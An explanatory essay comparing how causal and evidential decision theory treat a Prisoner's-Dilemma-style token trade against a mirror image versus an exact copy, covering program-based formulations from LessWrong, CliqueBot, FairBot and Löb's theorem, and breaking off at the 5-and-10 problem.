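# Mirror Images and Exact Copies in Causal Decision Theory

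## What does causal decision theory say about a mirror image and about a copy?

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that a rational agent should judge an act only by what it would cause, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, it is the prevailing view among those who distinguish it from its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT). EDT holds that an agent should judge an act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent performs it. The two theories agree about most choices but disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause, as in a game against one's own duplicate.

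In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Nate Soares describes a game he calls the token trade. Two players sit in separate rooms, one red and one green, and cannot communicate. The player in the red room starts with a green token, and the player in the green room starts with a red one. Each must either keep the token or give it to the organizer, who passes it to the other player. A token is worth $200 to a player whose room matches its color and $100 to a player whose room doesn't. Your winnings are as follows.

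| | Other player gives | Other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You give | $200 | $0 |
| You keep | $300 | $100 |

Suppose the other room is empty and a wire joins its buttons to yours, so that when you press "give" or "keep", the same button goes down there. The other move is your mirror image because your choice causes it, as your body causes its reflection. Now suppose there is no wire and the other room contains an exact copy of you, a separate agent with the same program and inputs. The copy will do what you do as surely as the wired button did, but your choice does not cause its choice.

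A causal decision theorist gives the token in the game with the wire and collects $200. The same theorist keeps the token when playing against the copy. The copy reasons the same way and keeps its own token, so each ends with $100.

Leslie (1991) seems to have been the first to draw the contrast, asking in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* why someone who controls a reflection should deny controlling an exact double in a symmetric universe. The idea of a "mirror image" that even a follower of CDT cooperates with comes from *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong of agents written as programs.

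### Expected utility and dominance

Both theories rank acts by expected utility. To calculate it, we list the states of the world that may affect the result, multiply the value of each possible result by a probability, and add the products. The theories differ in which probability they use, and a small example shows why this matters.

In his textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she has no fun, and passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she doesn't study, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. She reasons that not studying is better whether she is going to pass (5 against 1) or fail (−2 against −8). Not studying therefore *dominates* studying, meaning that it gives a better result in every state.

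Her reasoning is bad because an argument from dominance holds only when the states are independent of the acts, and studying changes her chance of passing. If that chance is 90 percent when she studies and 20 percent when she does not, the expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and the expected value of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

A state can be independent of an act in two senses. It is *probabilistically* independent if learning of the act would not change the state's probability, and *causally* independent if the act has no influence on it. Followers of EDT require probabilistic independence, while followers of CDT require causal independence. Schwarz remarks that each side accuses the other of something like the student's mistake.

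The token trade is a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game theory example in which each of two people does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if neither does. In each column of the table, keeping pays more than giving, $300 against $200 and $100 against $0. So keeping dominates giving, provided that the other player's move is independent of yours. A stranger's move is both causally and probabilistically independent of yours, while a reflection's move depends on yours in both ways. An exact copy's move is causally independent of yours but probabilistically as dependent on it as possible, which is why the two theories disagree about the copy.

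### Two ways to suppose that one acts

The difference is a single symbol. P stands for the agent's probabilities, U for the value of a result, *a* for an act and *s* for a state.

EDT: value of *a* = sum over all *s* of P(*s* | *a*) × U(*a*, *s*)

CDT: value of *a* = sum over all *s* of P(*s* | do(*a*)) × U(*a*, *s*)

P(*s* | *a*) is an ordinary conditional probability, the probability the agent would give *s* on learning that it does *a*. P(*s* | do(*a*)) is how likely *s* would be if something set the act to *a* from outside. Setting a variable this way is called an *intervention*. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes interventions using the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each relevant fact is a node, and arrows run from causes to their effects. To intervene on the agent's act, one cuts every arrow leading into its node, sets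 the node to *a*, and works out the effects along the arrows leading out. Only what lies downstream of the act can change. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) presents EDT and CDT as the same calculation, run on the uncut graph for EDT and on the cut graph for CDT.

Schwarz motivates cutting the graph with an old story from the tobacco companies, who suggested in the 1950s that smoking does not cause cancer and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In the example, you believe this story, smoking is worth 1 to you, and cancer is worth −10. You think the probability of cancer is 80 percent if you smoke and 20 percent if you do not. By the EDT formula, smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −2, so you should abstain. But if the story is true, abstaining does nothing for your health, because you either have the gene or you do not. When you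 cut the arrow from the gene to smoking, the probability of cancer is the same for both acts, so smoking comes out ahead by 1. Defenders of EDT reply that you would notice your desire to smoke, and that once you have taken it into account, smoking gives you no further evidence about the gene. Even so, the example shows why CDT is appealing, since an agent should want good results, and mere signs of them have no value in themselves.

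Older formulations of CDT do not use graphs. Robert Stalnaker, and later Allan Gibbard and William Harper, used the probability of the conditional "if I were to do *a*, then *s* would obtain". David Lewis divided the possibilities into *dependency hypotheses*, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts, and averaged the value of an act over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the versions agree in any case that meets their background assumptions. Lewis's version is the most illuminating here, as the next calculation shows.

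### The calculation for each opponent

Let *p* be your probability that the copy gives. No causal arrow runs from your move to the copy's, so intervening on your move doesn't change *p*.

Giving: 200*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 200*p*

Keeping: 300*p* + 100 × (1 − *p*) = 100 + 200*p*

Keeping your token wins by $100 whatever *p* is, because your own token is worth $100 to you. The copy's token is worth $200 to you, but on the causal view, what you do with yours doesn't affect whether you get it. Soares and Fallenstein do the same calculation with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 and get 2*p* for cooperating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting.

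If you follow CDT and know that the copy does too, you should expect the copy to keep its token, so *p* should be at or near zero. You then expect $100 from keeping and nothing from giving. CDT's verdict therefore does not depend on ignorance about the copy. An agent can foresee the poor result exactly and still find nothing it can cause that would improve it.

With the wire in place, there is an arrow from your move to the other one, so setting your move to "give" also sets the reflection's move to "give". The probability that the other move is "give" is 1 under do(give) and 0 under do(keep). You can therefore produce only two results, both giving for $200 or both keeping for $100, and giving is better. The table also lists $300 and $0, but none of your acts leads to either, so the argument from dominance fails as it did for the student.

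In Lewis's terms, you have two dependency hypotheses about the copy. You assign probability *p* to the hypothesis that it gives no matter what you do, and 1 − *p* to the hypothesis that it keeps no matter what you do. Keeping is better under both. You have only one hypothesis about the reflection, that it does whatever you do, and giving is better under that hypothesis.

EDT treats the two games the same, because given that you give, the other move is certainly "give", whether it is a reflection's or a copy's.

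| | Mirror image | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Giving, by CDT | $200 | 200*p* |
| Keeping, by CDT | $100 | 100 + 200*p* |
| Giving, by EDT | $200 | $200 |
| Keeping, by EDT | $100 | $100 |

### Effect, not correlation

These results are consistent. The reflection and the copy both always match the causal decision theorist's move, but she doesn't count the match itself as a reason to give in either case. She gives in the game with the wire because her choice *causes* the other move, and she would ignore the match there too if it came about in some other way.

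Leslie imagines an actor who, like an imperfect mirror, watches you and tries to imitate what you do but sometimes fails. He rightly calls this a genuine case of causation. If the actor is in the other room, can see into yours, and succeeds 80 percent of the time, then by the CDT formula giving is worth 0.8 × 200 = $160 and keeping is worth 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100 = $140. (The break-even success rate is 75 percent.) So a causal decision theorist gives to this actor but keeps against a copy, even though the copy's move always matches yours and the actor's sometimes doesn't. The verdicts differ because your move influences the actor's but not the copy's.

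Philosophers have debated whether one *should* care so much about what causes what, mainly by discussing Newcomb's problem. A closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and an open box holds $1,000. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the choice can no longer affect what is in the closed box and taking the open one as well adds $1,000. An evidential decision theorist takes the closed box alone. If you are 95 percent confident that the prediction matches your choice, whichever choice you make, the EDT formula values the closed box alone at $950,000 and both boxes at $51,000.

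Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same problem. He pointed out that the best way to predict a person is to make a replica, put it in a replica of the person's situation, and see what it does. The problem then no longer needs a predictor, and you get your million if and only if your replica declines its thousand. The token trade has the same form. Your own token, worth $100 to you, corresponds to the thousand in the open box, and the other player's token, worth $200, corresponds to the million.

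Lewis also worked out how accurate a replica has to be before the theories disagree. Let *r* be the smaller prize divided by the larger. EDT favors declining the smaller prize when the average reliability of the match is above (1 + *r*)/2. With Newcomb's sums that is 0.5005, barely above chance. In the token trade, *r* is one half and the threshold is 0.75, the same as for the actor. The thresholds match because EDT treats a partner who merely resembles you the way CDT treats only a partner whom you influence. An exact copy is the extreme case of such resemblance, and Lewis thought dilemmas between people who are somewhat alike were "deplorably common in real life".

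He held that it is rational to defect (he said "to rat") however alike the partners are, and "no matter how certain they may be that they will decide alike". His reason, as in the calculation above, was that your partner will defect or not regardless of what you do, and in either case you are better off defecting.

### Soares's "mirror token trade"

Soares thinks this verdict is a plain failure. He bases this on a game he calls the "mirror token trade", in which he clones you and makes you play against the clone. Despite the game's name, the clone is an exact copy rather than a mirror image in the sense used so far, because it makes its own choice and your choice does not cause it. So when he writes that CDT fails at this game, he is talking about the exact-copy case, in which the causal decision theorist keeps the token.

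The two rooms differ in color, so a clone in the green room does not see exactly what you see in the red one, and that could lead the two of you to act differently. For readers who worry about this, Soares replaces the person with a deterministic computer program that cannot tell red from green. The two players then have the same inputs as well as the same code.

His causal graph for the game has nodes for your decision (*Give?*), the other player's decision (*TheirDecision*) and the money. Both decisions affect the money. Both players come from a single template, but after the copying neither decision affects the other. Altair's graph for the Prisoner's Dilemma is similar, with a node for "common causes" above the two decisions. Intervening on your decision cuts the arrow to it from the common causes but keeps the arrow from them to your opponent's decision. This removes the only path through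 which your decision could be evidence about your opponent's.

According to Soares, CDT overlooks a connection that is logical rather than causal. *Give?* and *TheirDecision* must have the same value because they are the results of one program run on the same inputs. When an agent overwrites *Give?* with "yes" and leaves *TheirDecision* as it was, it evaluates a situation in which the same program returns two different answers. Soares and Fallenstein similarly object that CDT holds one agent's action constant while varying the other's, even though it is impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects.

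This describes the procedure correctly. The calculation for the copy does use the $300 and $0 payoffs, which the agent knows nobody will receive. But "overlooks" may be too strong if it suggests that causal decision theorists have failed to notice the link between the two decisions. Lewis grants that the partners may be certain to decide alike, and still defects. He denies that this certainty bears on what would happen *if* he acted otherwise. So the disagreement is less about whether the link exists than about whether an agent should assume that the link still holds when it supposes that it acts differently.

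Soares and Fallenstein also make a point about timing that narrows the disagreement. Suppose you are a programmer who can change one agent's code after the copying but before the game. You should then make that agent defect, they say, and CDT is right about this, because your change affects only one player. If you write the code before the copying, you should not make it defect. A causal decision theorist can agree, because a change to the template causes both moves, just as a person's movement causes their reflection's. The only possible results are then $200 if the program gives and $100 if it keeps.

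The answer therefore depends on where in the graph the intervention is made, which the formula does not specify. Soares and Fallenstein complain that CDT is underspecified because it needs a graph in which the agent's action is a single node but has no rule for drawing one. The calculations above gave the copy's move its own node. If both moves shared one node, giving would have the higher expected utility under the same formula.

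## How can a program tell its mirror image from its copy?

Contributors to the LessWrong discussion behind the term "mirror image" tried to define CDT for an agent that is a program in a world that is also a program. They hoped the agent could read the world's code and work out where its choice makes a difference, so that nobody would have to draw a causal graph by hand.

### A world without inputs

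Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) describes a deterministic world that contains a deterministic agent. Both are functions in the programming language Python. The function world() calls agent() and returns the utility of the outcome, and the agent can read the source code of both. Newcomb's problem looks like this, where an output of 1 means taking only the closed box and 2 means taking both:

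```
def world():
    open_box = 1000
    closed_box = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return closed_box + (open_box if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction, and the second is the choice. Neither function takes an input, so each is a *constant program*, meaning that its code alone determines its output.

It may seem pointless for an agent to try to influence an output that the code has already fixed. Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) replies that the agent usually doesn't know the output, and that it stands in an unusual relation to one kind of fact. It can't normally work out in advance whether "agent() == 1" is true, but it can make the statement true by returning 1. So it can look for proofs of what follows from each output it might return:

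agent() == 1 implies world() == 1000000

agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000

Nesov calls such a pair a *moral argument* because it justifies an action, though it has nothing to do with ethics. In logic, an implication is true whenever its first half is false. The statement about the action the agent does not take is therefore true whatever payoff it names, and only the statement about the action it takes constrains the payoff. Slepnev's agent searches for proofs of this kind up to a fixed length, picks the largest payoff it finds, and returns the matching action. In Newcomb's problem, it takes only the closed box and gets the million.

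Both authors were building on Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the origin of updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai's agent is a program S that receives an input X and must return an output Y. It has a list of world programs it cares about and a utility for every way they might run. For each Y, it forms a probability distribution over the possible histories E of those programs, and it returns the Y with the highest value:

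value of Y = sum over all E of P_Y(E) × U(E)

This has the same form as the formula for CDT, but with P_Y in place of the probability under do(*a*). P_Y gives the agent's probabilities for how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X. Dai leaves P_Y to be calculated by an unspecified "mathematical intuition". In Nesov's variant, *ambient decision theory* (ADT), the agent formally proves the connections between its output and the world. The name refers to the agent's ability to control the world from anywhere its output matters, not only from where its body is.

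Dai distinguishes two kinds of consequences that can follow when a subroutine S returns an output Y. The *computational consequences* occur in programs that call S and receive Y from it. The *logical consequences* also include effects in programs that never call S but call a different subroutine, S′, that always returns the same output as S. The distinction between a mirror image and a copy is almost the same.

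### Simulator, Correlator and Executive

In March 2012, the LessWrong user gRR proposed a definition of CDT for constant programs. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* divides the thinking part of an agent into three modules.

The *Simulator* takes the code of a function without inputs, X(), and runs it for at most L steps. If the run finishes and returns x, the Simulator has proved that X() = x. Otherwise, X() remains unknown.

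The *Correlator* takes the code of two functions and searches for a proof of length at most P that they return the same value. It relies on structural similarity between the two pieces of code, so it can succeed without running either function.

The *Executive* divides the computing time between the other two, steers them toward moral arguments, and returns the best action it finds.

The modules can use each other's results. For example, once the Correlator has proved that A() = B(), the Simulator can evaluate "return 1 if A() equals B(), otherwise 2" without running A or B.

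gRR defines a CDT agent as one with a Simulator but no Correlator. UDT and ADT agents have both. A CDT agent can therefore learn what another program returns only by running it, and it can never run its own copy to the end, because the copy would have to run the agent in turn.

gRR also wanted the Correlator to help with a harder version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor has nearly the same source code as the agent but far less computing time. The predictor fills the closed box only if it can prove in that time that the agent will take just that box. An agent that runs the predictor finds out what is in the box and then has no reason to leave the thousand behind. gRR expected that if the Executive started with small L and P and raised them gradually, the Correlator would prove early on that the agent and predictor return the same output. The post does not prove this, but the example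 shows that gRR wanted the Correlator to recognize near copies as well as exact ones.

In the comments, gRR suggested that a Correlator might be able to find every such equality by running code and comparing sources. A reader doubted this because f() + g() always equals g() + f(), but an agent too weak to run f or g can't show this by running them, and the two expressions differ as text. gRR replied by defining addition as repeated steps of 1 and showing that swapping the two numbers leads back to the same code. The agent could then apply this general fact to f and g. But gRR conceded that the agent would have to evaluate and compare pieces of code that appear nowhere in the world program, which makes the Correlator seem closer to a general theorem prover than to a tool for comparing texts.

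### The token trade in code

When a reader asked for a more detailed definition of the CDT agent, gRR gave a simple algorithm. Let U() be the world program.

1. Divide the available computing steps by the number of functions in U(), and call the result L.
2. Evaluate U(), spending at most L steps on each function.
3. If a function takes too long, put an unknown, x_i, in place of its result and continue with the function that called it.
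4. U() is now a formula in these unknowns, one of which stands for the agent's own output.
5. Assume a probability distribution over the other unknowns, if there are any, and return the output that maximizes the formula's expected value.

To write the token trade this way, let 1 stand for "give" and 0 for "keep".

```
def payoff(mine, other):
    return 100 * (1 - mine) + 200 * other

def U_mirror():
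    return payoff(Self(), Self())

def U_copy():
    return payoff(Self(), Copy())
```

The first term of the payoff is the value of your own token if you keep it, and the second is the value of the other player's token if you receive it. Copy() has the same source code as Self() but a different name.

In U_mirror(), the algorithm can evaluate the payoff function easily, but Self() takes too long. It puts *x* in place of Self() and gets:

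100(1 − *x*) + 200*x* = 100 + 100*x*

The agent doesn't need a probability distribution because its own output is the only unknown. Returning 1 earns $200 and returning 0 earns $100, so the agent gives its token.

In U_copy(), both Self() and Copy() take too long. They are different functions, so the algorithm introduces two unknowns, *x* and *y*:

100(1 − *x*) + 200*y*

The agent now needs a probability for *y*. If *p* is the probability that *y* = 1, the expected value is 100(1 − *x*) + 200*p*, which is 200*p* for giving and 100 + 200*p* for keeping, so the agent keeps its token. These expected values are the same as those from the causal graph for an exact copy.

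The verdict depends on whether *x* and *y* are one unknown or two. Raising *x* from 0 to 1 costs the agent its own $100 token, and if *y* rises with it, the agent gains $200.

Step 5 also assumes that *p* is the same whether the agent gives or keeps. Suppose instead that *y* = 1 has probability *q*₁ if the agent gives and *q*₀ if it keeps. Giving is then better whenever 200(*q*₁ − *q*₀) is more than 100, that is, whenever *q*₁ exceeds *q*₀ by more than one half. For an exact copy, *q*₁ is 1 and *q*₀ is 0, so giving is better. One reader's conclusion from the algorithm, that "any reasonable probability distribution" leads to defection, is true only if the distribution for the copy's output does not depend on the agent's own output. CDT assumes this independence, and the algorithm adopts it without deriving it from the code.

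An agent with a Correlator compares Self() with Copy(), proves that they return the same value, and replaces *y* with *x*, so it doesn't need a distribution for *y* in this game. U_copy() then reduces to 100 + 100*x*, and the agent gives.

### One name or two

The same reader had objected to gRR's definition. In the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, the world program makes two identical calls to the agent, and nothing in the code distinguishes them. The reader asked whether an agent that defects picks one of the calls at random as "myself" and treats the other as "not myself".

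gRR answered that two calls to Self() are the case of playing against a mirror image. Even CDT "knows that it directly influences both parts", and so it cooperates. (By the same reasoning, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor calls Self(), a case gRR links to uncertainty about being the simulated agent.) To model a game against a copy properly, one must give the second agent a function with a different name but the same source code. The reader accepted this.

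According to the post, the Simulator cannot prove even that Self() = Self(), however large L is, which suggests that two calls should leave two unknowns. The comment adds a rule that calls to the same function share one unknown. This changes the original proposal more than it may seem to, because the rule is itself a very weak Correlator that establishes that two outputs are equal from their shared name. On this reading, the CDT agent and the UDT agent both merge unknowns, but the CDT agent uses only a function's name, while the UDT agent also examines its contents.

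### The same game under other names

Suppose the organizer of the token trade puts one file containing Self() on two computers, one in each room, and starts both. A programmer could describe this by writing Self() twice, because the same file runs in both rooms, or by writing Self() and Copy(), because there are two computers. Both descriptions are accurate. The file is a common cause of the two runs, but neither run affects the other, so if a stray particle flipped the red room's result from "give" to "keep", the green room's result would stay the same. Yet gRR's algorithm gives the token under the first description and keeps it under the second.

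One can also get both verdicts without changing the name "Copy". Suppose the function consists of a single instruction:

```
def Copy():
    return Self()
```

When the algorithm evaluates this function, it reaches Self(), runs out of steps, and puts *x* in its place. Copy() therefore also returns *x*, only one unknown remains, and the agent gives, winning $200. If the programmer replaces the call to Self() with the full text of Self(), the algorithm introduces *y* and the agent keeps, winning only $100. Programmers often switch between these two forms to remove duplicated code or make a program faster, because the switch normally leaves every result unchanged.

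Nesov warned against relying on such features of the text eighteen months before gRR's post. *Controlling Constant Programs* points out that we can replace every call to agent() with the agent's code. The world program then no longer calls the agent, and nothing in it marks the part the agent controls. If we do this to U_mirror(), the same block of text appears twice, and the reader's question about which one is "myself" arises again.

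The algorithm also depends on names to find the agent. In a comment on Slepnev's post, a world program calls agent1() and agent2(), while the agent's name for its own code is agent3(). If we write the token trade as payoff(agent1(), agent2()), neither of the formula's two unknowns has the agent's name. gRR's CDT agent then has nothing to maximize, so it rates giving and keeping as equally good. An agent with a Correlator can prove that all three functions return the same value and so give its token.

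Even in U_copy(), an exact copy would have trouble identifying itself. It has the same source code as Self(), so if that code instructs it to find the unknown for Self(), the copy will take the other player's move for its own. The mistake doesn't show because the game is symmetric. A reader of Nesov's post proposed giving each call a "player id" for games in which the payoffs differ. But then the two calls have different inputs, so the players are no longer exact copies in the sense used here.

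A Correlator makes an agent less sensitive to how the world program is written, but some sensitivity remains. Another reader of Slepnev's post observed that an agent with finite resources may be able to prove something about one program that it can't prove about another, even if both compute the same function. Nesov also considers a predictor whose code need not resemble the agent's. If Copy() is a long, tangled rewrite of Self(), a search limited to proofs of length P may not find a proof that the two are equal. The Executive needs that proof in order to give, and without it may do no better than the CDT agent. A larger P can solve this problem for the UDT agent, but no increase in L lets the CDT agent run its copy to the end.

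Researchers have met a similar difficulty in games where each player submits a program that can read the other programs' code. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call an early set of solutions to such games "very brittle". They instead study programs that simulate their opponents and treat two opponents the same if they act the same. Some programmers use much cruder tests. Daniel Filan, interviewing Oesterheld in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), recalls a tournament in which many entries cooperated if the opponent's code contained a string that, on its own, would mean "I will cooperate with you". Filan doubts that this quite makes sense, but thinks such tricks can be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation.

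### What the code leaves out

A causal decision theorist can reply that these examples count against gRR's algorithm and leave CDT itself untouched. CDT is about events. A call in the text of a program is not an event, but a run of a function on a machine is, and to apply CDT we need to know how many runs there are and which of them affect which. The version of the token trade with a wire is easy to write in these terms:

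```
def U_wire():
    x = Self()
    return payoff(x, x)
```

Here Self() runs once and its result serves as both moves. In U_mirror(), Self() may run twice. If the two runs happen on separate computers, neither affects the other, so a causal decision theorist should treat the game as one against a copy and keep the token. gRR claims that even CDT cooperates when there are two calls. This is true of the algorithm, but not generally of CDT as philosophers define it.

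The table compares the two views, assuming that each call starts a separate run.

| Source of the other player's move | Formula left by gRR's algorithm | gRR's algorithm | CDT applied to runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result of the agent's own run | 100 + 100*x* | Give | Give |
| A second call to Self() | 100 + 100*x* | Give | Keep |
| Copy(), which only calls Self() | 100 + 100*x* | Give | Keep |
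| Copy(), with the full text of Self() | 100(1 − *x*) + 200*y* | Keep | Keep |

The causal graph for two runs has the same shape as Soares's graph for the clones, with the code in place of the template. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* gives the general rule for calculating with such a graph. To get the probability of a complete outcome, we multiply together the probability of each node given its direct causes. Here the product is:

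P(code) × P(run 1 | code) × P(run 2 | code) × P(money | run 1, run 2)

Intervening on a node deletes its factor. If run 1 is yours, do(run 1 = give) removes the second factor and leaves the third unchanged, so the probability that run 2 returns "give" is still *p*. The names of the functions don't appear in this calculation, so changing them can't affect the result.

This reply answers the objection about names, but it requires facts that aren't in the code. The code may not even specify how many times Self() runs. Because Self() has no inputs, a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, might run it once and use the result twice. U_mirror() then behaves like U_wire(), because the stored result does the job of the wire, and CDT recommends giving instead of keeping. An agent that has read only the source code therefore can't tell which game it is in.

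EDT needs outside information too, since a table of payoffs doesn't contain the conditional probabilities in EDT's formula. Still, Arbital fairly criticizes many academic discussions of CDT for treating the required probabilities as "heaven-sent". To build a CDT agent that reads the code of its world, we also have to tell it how to derive a causal graph from that code.

Nesov would not want the agent to rely on such a graph even if someone supplied it. One of the examples in *Controlling Constant Programs* is a version of Newcomb's problem that takes the agent's action as an explicit input but leaves the prediction inside another function. The token trade would look like this:

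```
def U_act(mine):
    return payoff(mine, Copy())
```

Nesov considers this the same problem as U_copy(), written in a way that leads the agent to focus on *mine* and overlook an equally important dependence through Copy(). A causal graph that gives the agent's act its own node has the same form. The causal decision theorist thinks *mine* correctly marks the one thing the act can change, while Nesov thinks it biases the agent. They can agree on every line of the code and on what both functions will return, so reading the code more closely won't settle their disagreement.

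## Why can an agent not work out what its copy will do?

The simplest way to find out what a program will return is to run it. An agent that tries this on its exact copy never gets an answer, and a faster computer doesn't help.

If the agent in the token trade begins by running Copy() to see whether it gives, Copy() begins by running a copy of its own, because it has the same code, and so on without end. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this an infinite regress in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. No agent of this kind can finish. If the agent finished in T steps, its copy would also take T steps. To use the copy's answer, the agent would have to complete all T of those steps and at least one more of its own, so T would have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible for any finite number.

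A time limit lets the agent finish, but it still doesn't learn what its copy will do. If it stops the simulation after L steps and then decides, it takes more than L steps in total. The copy does too, so the simulation always stops before the copy decides. Raising L doesn't help, because the copy then takes longer too. This is why gRR's Simulator, which can only run code, always leaves the copy's output unknown. This happens even with simple programs, and an outside observer with a larger step limit could run the same program and see the result.

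A little randomness can end the regress. Cooper and colleagues describe a program, designed by Oesterheld, that cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and does whatever the simulated opponent does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates without simulating its opponent. With ε = 0.1, this takes nine simulations on average. Each earlier simulation then copies the cooperation of the one it started, so both programs cooperate.

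This only works if each level draws new random numbers. A simulation that received exactly the agent's own numbers would repeat the agent's decision to simulate, and the regress would return. For programs that share a list of random numbers, Cooper and colleagues remove some from the front of the list before passing it to the simulation. But then the simulated program has different inputs from the agent, so it isn't strictly an exact copy.

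### Reading the copy instead of running it

An agent can also read its copy's code, as gRR's Correlator does. To know that their outputs are equal, it only has to check that the copy's code matches its own, character by character. For code of a given length, this check takes no longer if the program would run for a year than if it would run for a second. The agent doesn't learn what either output is, but knowing that they are equal is enough to rule out the $300 and $0 results in the token trade.

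Game theorists have studied this idea in games where players submit programs that read each other's code. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. (A program can contain a description of its own text by a standard programming trick called *quining*.)

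Two CliqueBots playing the token trade both give and get $200 each. If you replace yours with any other program, the remaining CliqueBot keeps its token, and you get at most $100. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is what the economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named a *program equilibrium*. A causal decision theorist choosing a program to send against CliqueBot would also send CliqueBot, because the opponent reads the submitted code, so the choice of program affects the opponent's move. The disagreement about copies arises only when the agent inside the room makes the choice and nobody can read it in time to react.

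CliqueBot's test is very strict. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code, even though the comment doesn't change how it runs, or if one is translated from Python into C++.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program whose choice depends on what its opponent does, not on how the opponent's code is written. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs and proofs. If PA proves only true statements about programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

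Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This case is harder to work out because each program seems to be waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first. When Critch put a version of the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, none of them got it right at first, and most expected both programs to fail to find a proof and defect.

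□φ stands for the statement "φ has a proof in PA". Löb's theorem is that if PA proves "□φ implies φ", then PA proves φ. So PA can prove "□φ implies φ" only when it can also prove φ itself. This is surprising because we expect anything with a proof to be true. The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself.

1. Logicians can construct a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ".
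2. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then "if ψ has a proof, then φ" has one too. PA can also verify the proof of ψ, so "ψ has a proof" has a proof. Putting these together gives a proof of φ.
3. PA can carry out step 2 itself, so it proves "if ψ has a proof, then φ has a proof".
4. By assumption, PA proves "if φ has a proof, then φ". Combined with step 3, this gives "if ψ has a proof, then φ".
5. But that sentence is equivalent to ψ. PA has therefore proved ψ, can verify that it has done so, and concludes φ.

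Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and let B be the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A implies B. In the same way, □B implies A. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each half, so □(A and B) implies A and B. PA can prove all of this from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A and B", so both searches succeed.

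Slepnev first proved this. Barasz and colleagues give the proof for two separate FairBots to show that it doesn't rely on their being identical. FairBots cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages, but CliqueBots can't.

FairBot as defined so far searches through infinitely many proofs, so no real computer could run it. Critch studied a version, FairBot_k, that checks only proofs of up to *k* characters. For this he needed a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". Suppose the axioms prove that, for every *k*, if p(*k*) has a proof of at most f(*k*) characters, then p(*k*) is true. If f grows fast enough, the axioms also prove p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. With an efficient way of encoding proofs, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm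 of *k*. FairBot_k easily meets this condition, because its f(*k*) is *k* itself.

So FairBot_k defects against its copy when *k* is too small for any useful proof, and cooperates when *k* is large. More computing power helps FairBot_k, but it doesn't help an agent that simulates its copy. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved the result for large *k* in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists finding an explicit threshold for *k* as an open problem.

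An agent that searches for proofs can also fail to work out what its copy will do. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called AntiBot, which looks for a proof of up to *k* characters that AntiBot defects against AntiBot. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Such a proof can't exist, because AntiBot would find it and cooperate, making the proven statement false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects against its copy, but neither program can prove this within *k* characters. We have just proved it ourselves, and a program with a larger limit could too.

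### The danger of proving one's own act

When FairBot proves that its copy will cooperate, the proof also shows that FairBot itself will cooperate, since the two run the same code. This causes no trouble because FairBot follows a fixed rule and never compares its options. In the token trade, it would give its token even to a program that always gives, although keeping the token would earn $300 instead of $200. An agent that compares its options must work out what would happen if it acted differently, and knowing what it will actually do can mislead it.

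*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the danger with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent and its world are both programs, and the world pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. One would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10.

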